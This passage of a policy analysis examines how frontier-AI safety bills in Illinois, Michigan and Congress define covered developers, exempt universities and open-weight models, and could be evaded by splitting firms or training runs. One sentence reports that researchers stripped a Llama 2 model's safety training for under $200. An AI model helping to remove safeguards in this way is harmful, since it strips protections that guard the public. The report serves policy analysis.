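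Illinois may treat public and private universities differently. The act applies to a "person", a term that covers businesses, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" suggests that everything on the list is nongovernmental, so the University of Illinois, a public body, could argue that the act doesn't apply to it. Northwestern University and the University of Chicago couldn't make that argument because they are private, although a model's danger doesn't depend on which kind of university developed it.

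H.R. 8094 is the bill most likely to apply to a university soon. It expressly covers nonprofits, and its performance criterion applies to models with as few as about a billion parameters. A private university that offered the public a small model with strong virology capabilities could be covered, unless the model was "fully open-source".

The acts protect some research by narrowing what counts as deployment. In Illinois, sharing a model mainly so that others can research, develop or evaluate it isn't deployment, so a university could send its model to colleagues elsewhere for those purposes without publishing a transparency report. The federal FRONTIER Act has a similar rule but mentions only developing and evaluating. Lending a model to a computer scientist to study how it works inside would therefore fall within the Illinois rule but perhaps not the federal one. Lending it to a chemist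 to study reactions would fall outside both, because the work has to be about the model itself. Neither rule removes the duty to publish a safety framework, which depends on the developer's size and applies even before deployment.

A bill is clearer if it exempts academic research expressly. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were engaging in academic research, so a university that sold access to a chatbot couldn't claim the exemption for those sales.

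A company could take advantage of the university exemption through a partnership. For example, the company might pay for the chips and have its engineers work with a professor's group, while the university formally runs the training. The university would publish a paper, and the company would get an exclusive licence to sell the model. If the law counts only the university as the developer, nobody has to publish a framework.

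The 2025 New York text partly addressed this by treating anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a model as its developer. But the clause applied only if the seller kept no rights, so the parties could avoid it by using an exclusive licence. The Illinois wording is harder to avoid because it defines a frontier developer as anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. A company that commissions and pays for a training run has arguably initiated it. A drafter who wanted an academic exemption could add that it ends when anyone uses the model commercially, whoever owns it.

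On balance, a spending test makes a university exemption from safety framework rules unnecessary. The test already spares universities doing ordinary research, and it gives companies no reason to run their training through a university. A legislature that relies on revenue alone needs an exemption more, and then it also has to police partnerships between companies and universities.

### Should a law exempt open-weight models?

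When a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers can test the model without the developer's permission, study its internal workings, and repeat one another's experiments. A hospital or a small company can run it on its own machines without sending data to anyone. Open models also give customers an alternative to the largest laboratories, and Amuse on X argues that this competition is often what actually disciplines them. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open-weight models and recommended that the government monitor them.

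The argument against exempting open-weight releases is that a developer can't take them back. If someone finds a dangerous use for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can block the request, suspend the account or withdraw the model. These measures don't work on copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards cheaply. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2023 that it had undone the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200.

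The FRONTIER Act shows how little the law can do once a model's weights are public. An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce would cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the banned model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and were acting in concert with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it without facing the penalty for violating an order, which is up to $10 million a day.

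Both arguments concern whether developers should release parameters. A duty to publish a safety framework leaves that choice to the developer but requires it to explain how it will decide. The duty burdens an open developer no more than a closed one, and it does more good, because only an assessment made before an open model's release can still prevent harm. Michigan's bill suits this purpose well because it would require the framework to explain how the developer's tests account for the possibility that others will misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, or use it to create another model.

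Under the FRONTIER Act, if a company has offered a model through its website and later releases the parameters, the release can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new transparency report. Illinois requires a new report only for a new model or a modified version, so a company that published an existing model's parameters without changing them might not owe one, even though the release could matter more for safety than any update.

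H.R. 8094 exempts "fully open-source" models but doesn't define the term, and LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* predicts that the definition will be disputed when the FTC writes its rules. On a loose reading, publishing a model's parameters would be enough, while a strict reading would also require the training code and detailed information about the training data. Most well-known open models, including DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama family, come without their training data, so they wouldn't qualify on the strict reading.

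The bill's other provisions support the strict reading. One of its four grounds for coverage is more than 10 million downloads a month, and people can download a model only if its developer has released the parameters. If every open-weight release were exempt, that ground would hardly ever apply.

The exemption also makes sense under the strict reading. H.R. 8094 is largely about disclosing training data, and the developer of a truly open model has already disclosed it. The developer might not have published test results or a plan for incidents, though, so the exemption could still leave some information undisclosed. Copying it into a law about safety frameworks would be a mistake, because a developer can publish a model's code and data without saying what it would consider too dangerous to release.

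### Who is the developer of a modified model?

Suppose a large company trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A firm with $5 million in yearly revenue downloads it and fine-tunes it on legal documents, using 10^22 operations at a cost of about $14,000. The firm sells the result to lawyers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's compute includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Adding the two figures gives 2.0001 × 10^26 operations, so the legal model is above the cutoff. If the firm counts as having trained the model, work that cost the firm $14,000 makes it a frontier developer.

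The text also allows a narrower reading that would exclude the firm. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the cutoff, and the firm used only 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the cutoff. If the original company's compute were enough, the quoted words would add nothing, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. The Illinois act has nearly the same wording and the same ambiguity.

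H.R. 8094 is clearer because it refers to computing "used by the entity" for the original training run and for later changes. The legal firm would almost certainly fall below the bill's compute cutoff, but its model might still meet the performance criterion.

Even on the broad reading, the FRONTIER Act would require little of the firm. Its transparency report would give a contact, a release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. It has no safety framework, so it would have few risk assessments to describe. In Illinois, a developer can use an existing model card (a short document that describes a model) for this purpose, as the law firm Cooley points out.

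The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, whatever the developer's size. The Illinois act's main section on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so the legal firm would have duties under the act but could not be fined under that section for ignoring them.

The broad reading produces its worst result when a big company in another industry modifies a model. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion in revenue does the same $14,000 of fine-tuning. Illinois would treat it as a large frontier developer and, from 2028, require it to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would exempt the insurer unless it also spent $1 billion on AI over three years.

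But the narrow reading has a drawback too, because the Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders only against frontier developers. If the legal firm isn't one, the Secretary couldn't issue an order against it, and an order against the original company wouldn't stop the firm from selling its version.

A minimum amount of compute for modifications, like the one in Massachusetts's SD 1909, would exempt both the legal firm and the insurer. But any sensible minimum would also exempt the modifications that worry people most, since removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute and can cost just $200.

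The original company is best placed to address that danger. It can fine-tune its own model before release to see what it does without its safeguards, then decide whether to publish the parameters. H.R. 8094 similarly divides the work by having a covered firm that builds on another covered model link to the original developer's disclosures, provided they comply with the rules, and account for its own significant changes. BSA asked for a similar division in South Korea.

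That division fails if the original model is exempt. Suppose the legal model met the performance ground and the firm had built it on a fully open-source model. The original developer wouldn't have had to publish any disclosures for the firm to link to, and the firm couldn't claim the exemption because it keeps its own version closed. It might then have to answer for the whole model, including the parts someone else made. The exemption would have moved the duty to a smaller company that is less able to carry it out.

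## Whether a developer can avoid coverage by splitting into smaller entities

A company's owners can create a new legal entity in a few days for a few hundred dollars. If a revenue test counted only the entity that trains the model, a large company could move its researchers into a subsidiary with no customers and escape the heavier duties. Most bills try to prevent this by combining the revenue of the developer and its affiliates. How well that works depends on how each bill defines "affiliate" and especially "control".

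### Affiliates and control

The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, uses the same words. This definition is common in American business law and covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, however many layers of ownership separate them.

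Illinois doesn't define "control". Anyone who holds more than half of a company's votes clearly has it. American securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. Under that definition, an investor with 30% of the votes might control a company whose other shareholders each hold few votes, but a regulator would need evidence of who makes the decisions.

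Ball's 2025 draft statute settles most of these cases by defining control. One entity controls another if it has at least 25% of the votes, can appoint a majority of the board, or otherwise exercises "a controlling influence". American banking law has a very similar test. The draft's spending clause refers to "affiliates under common control". A lawyer might read this as covering only sister companies, though the definition suggests that Ball meant to include parents and subsidiaries too.

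Michigan's HB 4668 covers "a person that has developed" sufficiently expensive models and doesn't count affiliates. The mid-sized firm from the earlier example trains four models a year, using about $35 million of computing for each. The total of $140 million exceeds the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill covers the firm. If the firm put each model in a separate subsidiary, no subsidiary would reach the threshold. The attorney general could ask a court to disregard the subsidiaries as shams, but American courts seldom disregard a subsidiary that keeps its own accounts and holds its own board meetings.

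### "Through an intermediary"

Unlike the usual formula, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate doesn't mention direct control. In the US House text, an affiliate is an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that is controlled by or under common control with the other entity "through such intermediary".

If a parent company owns all the shares in a laboratory, it controls the laboratory directly, so on a literal reading the two aren't affiliates. If the parent instead owned a holding company that owned the laboratory, the parent and the laboratory would be affiliates, but the holding company would be an affiliate of neither. The literal wording covers Alphabet and Google only because Alphabet owns Google through a company called XXVI Holdings.

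This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. The bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the higher tiers as "measured with affiliates over the preceding 36 months", and nothing in it suggests that the sponsors wanted to leave out the most ordinary kind of subsidiary. A court might supply the missing words to avoid an absurd result. But judges often assume that Congress means something when it changes familiar wording, and a developer facing penalties of up to $1 million a day would have every reason to argue that the omission was deliberate.

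Splitting into smaller entities is most likely to help a developer avoid coverage when a subsidiary trains the model. If the parent trains it, the parent's totals probably include its subsidiaries' revenue and spending anyway, because consolidated accounts normally do. Even when a subsidiary does the training, the government could argue that the parent "initiated the training" and is therefore a developer itself. Emergency orders also apply to people acting in concert with the developer, so they would still bind a parent that knowingly helped its subsidiary to disobey.

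The sponsors could fix the problem in Trahan's rewrite of the bill by inserting "directly or indirectly" before "controls" and making the reference to an intermediary optional.

### One firm in four arrangements

A hypothetical firm earns $900 million a year from customers, spends $500 million a year on AI development, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. As a single company, it is above the revenue threshold in Illinois. Its $1.5 billion of spending over three years also puts it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier and within Ball's test for safety frameworks.

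The firm now divides its work between two companies. A laboratory trains the model and spends $300 million a year. A sales company sells access to the model, spends $200 million a year on fine-tuning and testing, and pays the laboratory $300 million a year for its work. In this example, the fine-tuning is too small to make the sales company a frontier developer.

The laboratory falls below all three thresholds on its own figures. Its revenue of $300 million is below the Illinois threshold, and its spending of $900 million over three years is below the $1 billion threshold in the other two tests. Whether it must publish a safety framework depends on whether the law adds the sales company's figures to the laboratory's.

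If the sales company owns the laboratory, Illinois counts their combined revenue and Ball's draft counts their combined spending, so the laboratory remains covered under both. The FRONTIER Act would count both combined figures if it used the ordinary definition, but under its literal wording it counts neither.

The firm could instead spin off the laboratory by giving its shareholders shares in it, so that the same people own both companies. If one founder has most of the votes in each, the companies are under common control, and Illinois and Ball's draft treat them as affiliates. The FRONTIER Act, read literally, does so only if the founder holds the shares through another company. If ownership is widely spread, probably nobody controls either company and no bill adds their figures together, even though they have the same shareholders. In between, a fund with 30% of the votes in both companies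 would make them affiliates under the 25% rule in Ball's draft, while in Illinois a regulator would first have to show that 30% gave the fund control.

Suppose the founders own the laboratory, and its only link to the sales company is an exclusive licence. The laboratory can't sell its model to anyone else and depends on the sales company for all its revenue. It is unclear whether the Illinois act would treat such a contract as control. Ball's draft could cover this arrangement in two ways. The sales company might have "a controlling influence" over the laboratory, or it might itself count as a developer, because the draft includes anyone who sets a model's training objectives and directs its training. The sales company would then have spent $500 million a year, because Ball's definition of spending includes contracted services.

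In a joint venture where the sales company and an unrelated partner each own half of the laboratory, neither can outvote the other. Illinois could still try to treat the two owners and the laboratory as one developer, either by arguing that the owners control the laboratory jointly or by relying on its definition of a "person", which includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". Under Ball's draft, both owners' spending counts toward the laboratory's total because each has more than 25% of the votes.

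| Arrangement | Illinois adds revenue | Ball's draft adds spending | FRONTIER Act adds both, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spin-off, one founder controls both | Yes | Yes | Only through a holding company |
| Spin-off, scattered owners | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Exclusive licence | Unclear | Perhaps | No |
| Equal joint venture | Probably | Yes | No |

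No bill adds compute across affiliates, but this makes no difference in these arrangements because the model took 2 × 10^26 operations regardless of who owns the laboratory. Splitting the firm can remove the duty to publish a safety framework, but the laboratory remains a frontier developer in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, so it keeps the lighter duties.

### Stakes and deals in the industry

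Some AI companies already have structures like these, for reasons unrelated to safety laws. Court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. The same year, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI. Neither stake would meet Ball's 25% test, which counts only voting interests, although a regulator could still look for a controlling influence.

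Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is harder to classify if a bill doesn't define "control". Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, while OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appointed the board. If Microsoft's voting power matched its stake, the two companies would be affiliates under Ball's draft. But in March 2025, before the reorganisation, Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI but didn't control it.

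Companies as large as these pass the financial tests by themselves, so the answer makes no difference to them. It matters much more to a start-up with a big investor. Suppose a laboratory with $20 million in revenue trains a model above the cutoff, and a cloud company buys 26% of its votes. If Illinois adopted Ball's definition, it would add the cloud company's revenue to the laboratory's and treat the laboratory as large. If the cloud company bought only 24%, the laboratory would have just the lighter duties. Investors would probably respond by asking for non-voting shares.

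Another common structure leaves the smaller company independent while a larger one takes its staff and technology. In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its employees. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. Commentators usually explain these deals as a way to avoid the delay of a merger review. Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's deal anyway, decided that taking over the team and its know-how amounted to a merger, and cleared it.

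If a frontier laboratory licensed its model to another company, the model might not be covered by any safety framework. The laboratory would have trained the model but could be too small to need a framework. The other company would probably have one already, but Illinois requires it to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the FRONTIER Act has similar wording. A model that the company has only licensed may not count as its own until the company modifies it. Both texts require large developers to update their registration when ownership of a model changes, but a licence doesn't change ownership.

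### Dividing the training run

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. An unrelated company then buys the parameters and continues training with another 6 × 10^25. Training the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company used more than 10^26.

If one company trains a model and a second trains it further, each may use less computing than the cutoff even though their total exceeds it. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both count the original training run and whatever a later developer adds to "a preceding foundation model", so the finished model is a frontier model. It is unclear whether the second company is a frontier developer, and the same ambiguity affects modified open models. The second company is covered if the whole total counts, but not if only its own computing does. The first company isn't covered on either reading, because its model was below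 the cutoff when it stopped training.

Michigan's bill, which measures computing in dollars, has the same problem. At $140 million per 10^26 operations, each company used about $84 million of computing, and the bill doesn't specify whether the cost of the second company's model includes what the first company spent.

Splitting a training run is technically much easier than splitting a firm. Developers save copies of a model throughout training in case the hardware fails, and another company can continue from one of those copies. The commercial obstacle is bigger, because the first company has to hand over its most valuable asset. But two subsidiaries of the same group could pass a half-trained model between them at no cost, and the affiliate rules wouldn't address this because they add up affiliates' money but not their operations. Illinois could argue that the subsidiaries acted in concert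 and so were one "person" that had used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act uses the term "entity" without defining it, so the federal government would have to rely on the broad reading or show that the parent had initiated the whole run.

Casper and colleagues designed their definition of a developer with splitting in mind. It can include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so all the partners' compute would count. Anything a developer buys would count too, including a half-trained model. Their exemption for free resources still leaves a narrow gap. If one company published its model's parameters and another downloaded them without a contract between the two, the second could leave the first company's compute out of its total. The safeguard for a developer's own recent releases wouldn't apply to two companies with an unwritten understanding. They also leave open how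 to treat a model that many participants train together over the internet, each contributing a small share.

A better rule for divided training would count all the compute used to train a model, whoever performed it, and place the duties on whoever performed the last substantial part. That part would have to exceed a minimum, perhaps a tenth of the cutoff, so that the rule leaves out people who only fine-tune open models. If two companies each performed half of the training, both would be far above the minimum. A chain of eleven companies could still keep each share below it, but their coordination would be difficult to hide.

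### One year or three

A firm can also avoid a threshold by changing when it earns or spends money, which is easiest when the law measures by calendar year. Suppose a law covered firms that spent $1 billion on AI research in a calendar year. A firm could spend $900 million from July to December and another $900 million from January to June of the next year. It would have spent $1.8 billion in twelve months without reaching the threshold in either year, provided it spent less than $100 million in the other half of each year.

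Revenue is harder to schedule because customers decide when to buy, but a firm near the threshold may be able to shift some of it between years. The signed Illinois act counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms. A developer expecting $520 million could try to move a $30 million licensing deal from December to January. This would delay coverage by a year at most, unless the developer could move a larger amount every year.

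Michigan's twelve-month window is rolling, and which models fall within it depends on when the developer finishes them. A developer could finish a $60 million model every thirteen months and never have more than one in the window.

The FRONTIER Act and Ball's draft both prevent all of these tactics by totaling spending over a rolling 36-month period. A payment made in December still counts in January, and a developer would have to spread its spending over years to stay below $1 billion.

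A long window works less well after a split, because a new company has no past. Take the spin-off with scattered owners. Before the split, the firm spent about $42 million a month on AI, and afterwards the laboratory spends $25 million. If the firm's earlier spending counts toward the laboratory's total, that total falls like this over the following months:

$1,500 million − ($16.7 million × months since the split)

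The total would stay at or above $1 billion for 30 months, so the FRONTIER Act would keep the laboratory in the large tier for that long. If the earlier spending doesn't count, the laboratory starts from zero, and at $300 million a year its total would level off at $900 million, below the threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether the earlier spending counts. Its emergency orders bind a developer's "successors and assigns", but its definition of a large developer has no such wording.

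Ball's draft also adds a delay, because a developer's 120 days to publish a safety framework start only when its audited financial statements first show that its spending has reached the threshold. Private companies in the United States don't generally have to publish audited statements, and auditors take months to finish them. The FRONTIER Act gives a newly large developer 90 days from the date it qualifies, whether or not its accounts have been audited.

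### What firms did at other thresholds

The best-known evidence that firms avoid size thresholds comes from France, where many labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. From the size of that distortion, the paper estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

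Some of those firms may have changed only their paperwork. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) found that the cluster is far weaker in payroll records than in the head counts that firms report themselves. The compute cutoff may have the same weakness, because developers calculate their own totals. A developer that wanted to avoid the law could choose a favourable counting method, or stop a run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, without splitting into smaller entities.

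American banks behaved similarly after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, bunching below the thresholds. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, by Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao, uses this bunching to estimate what the rules cost banks. It finds that the costs were substantial but much lower than the banks' own estimates. Legislators should perhaps be sceptical, too, when developers describe the burden of a safety framework.

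The incentive to stay below an AI revenue threshold seems weaker. If a framework and a yearly audit cost $2 million, as assumed earlier, and half of each extra dollar of revenue is profit, a firm would gain by holding its revenue at $500 million only if its revenue would otherwise have been less than $504 million. A fast-growing company would usually go from below that range to above it in a single year. Splitting the firm would let it keep growing, but two boards, two sets of accounts and many contracts between the entities could easily cost more than $2 million a year.

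Apart from money, a developer might value the freedom to change its mind about its safety framework, which becomes enforceable once a law requires the developer to follow it. Developers in the FRONTIER Act's very large tier have more to avoid, because they face a licensed verifier and minimum standards. But a developer in that tier has spent at least $10 billion over three years, and it couldn't divide an organisation that large without its investors, staff and competitors noticing.

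The French and American studies could detect avoidance because they covered thousands of firms. With five or ten frontier developers, nobody could find a statistical cluster, and outside estimates of training compute are too rough to distinguish 9 × 10^25 operations from 1.1 × 10^26. Regulators would have to examine firms individually. The leaders are easy to examine, but a small laboratory just below a threshold is harder because journalists and analysts watch it less closely.

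Casper and colleagues present splitting as a loophole to close, but neither they nor the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act names a developer that has used it. This is only weak evidence that developers haven't tried it, because California's thresholds took effect in January 2026 and a company that restructured to avoid them would probably give another reason. For now, a developer is more likely to end up below a threshold unintentionally, through an ordinary minority stake or licensing deal.

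### Ways to prevent avoidance

Legislators can borrow rules from fields where firms have stronger reasons to look small. The US Small Business Administration reserves some government contracts for small firms, so it has had to deal with large firms that set up small ones. It presumes that a firm is affiliated with another if it got at least 70% of its revenue from that firm over three years, though the firm can try to show otherwise. This rule would cover the exclusive licence in the example, because the laboratory gets all its revenue from the sales company. Another rule would cover many spin-offs, because it lets the agency link a new firm to an old one if the old firm's key people run the new one in the same industry and the old firm supports it with contracts or money.

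A general anti-avoidance clause could go further and let a regulator disregard any arrangement made mainly to escape coverage. The reporting rule for bank transactions above $10,000 is a close precedent, since breaking up a payment to evade the report is a crime. Motive would be hard to prove, because a company that spins off its laboratory can usually point to a tax saving or an investor who wanted a separate business. The clause would therefore work best as a supplement to fixed rules about control, and mainly against crude schemes such as passing a half-trained model between two subsidiaries.

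Ownership records would help regulators notice when developers share owners. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require a privately held large developer to list every beneficial owner (someone who really benefits from the shares) who has held at least 5% of it in the past five years. But a firm that has split itself below the threshold doesn't have to file the list. Extending the duty to all frontier developers would fix this with little extra work, as most of them know who their main investors are. The lists would show whether two laboratories share backers, but not whether a contract binds them. For publicly traded companies, both texts require only the names of those who own at least half, so the lists would miss most of their large shareholders.

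The remaining option is to let a regulator designate a developer that falls below the thresholds, as the European Commission can. The FRONTIER Act doesn't allow this, because its regulator can only raise the thresholds. In American financial law, the Dodd-Frank Act lets a council of regulators bring a nonbank company under stricter supervision, and a special provision covers companies that organise themselves to evade the act. The act also kept some large banks under supervision even if they gave up their status as bank holding companies. When Zions, a bank in Utah, dissolved its holding company in 2018, it had to ask the council to release it from this supervision.

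Designation is practical when there are few developers, and it can cover arrangements that drafters didn't foresee. It also gives officials the discretion that small developers fear. The insurer MetLife challenged its designation and won in 2016, after a judge found that the council hadn't properly considered the costs. An AI law could limit the power to developers whose models exceed the compute cutoff, counting everyone's work on the model. It could also require the regulator to publish its reasons. The regulator could then require a safety framework from the laboratory in the example under any of the four arrangements, without affecting a start-up that trains smaller models.
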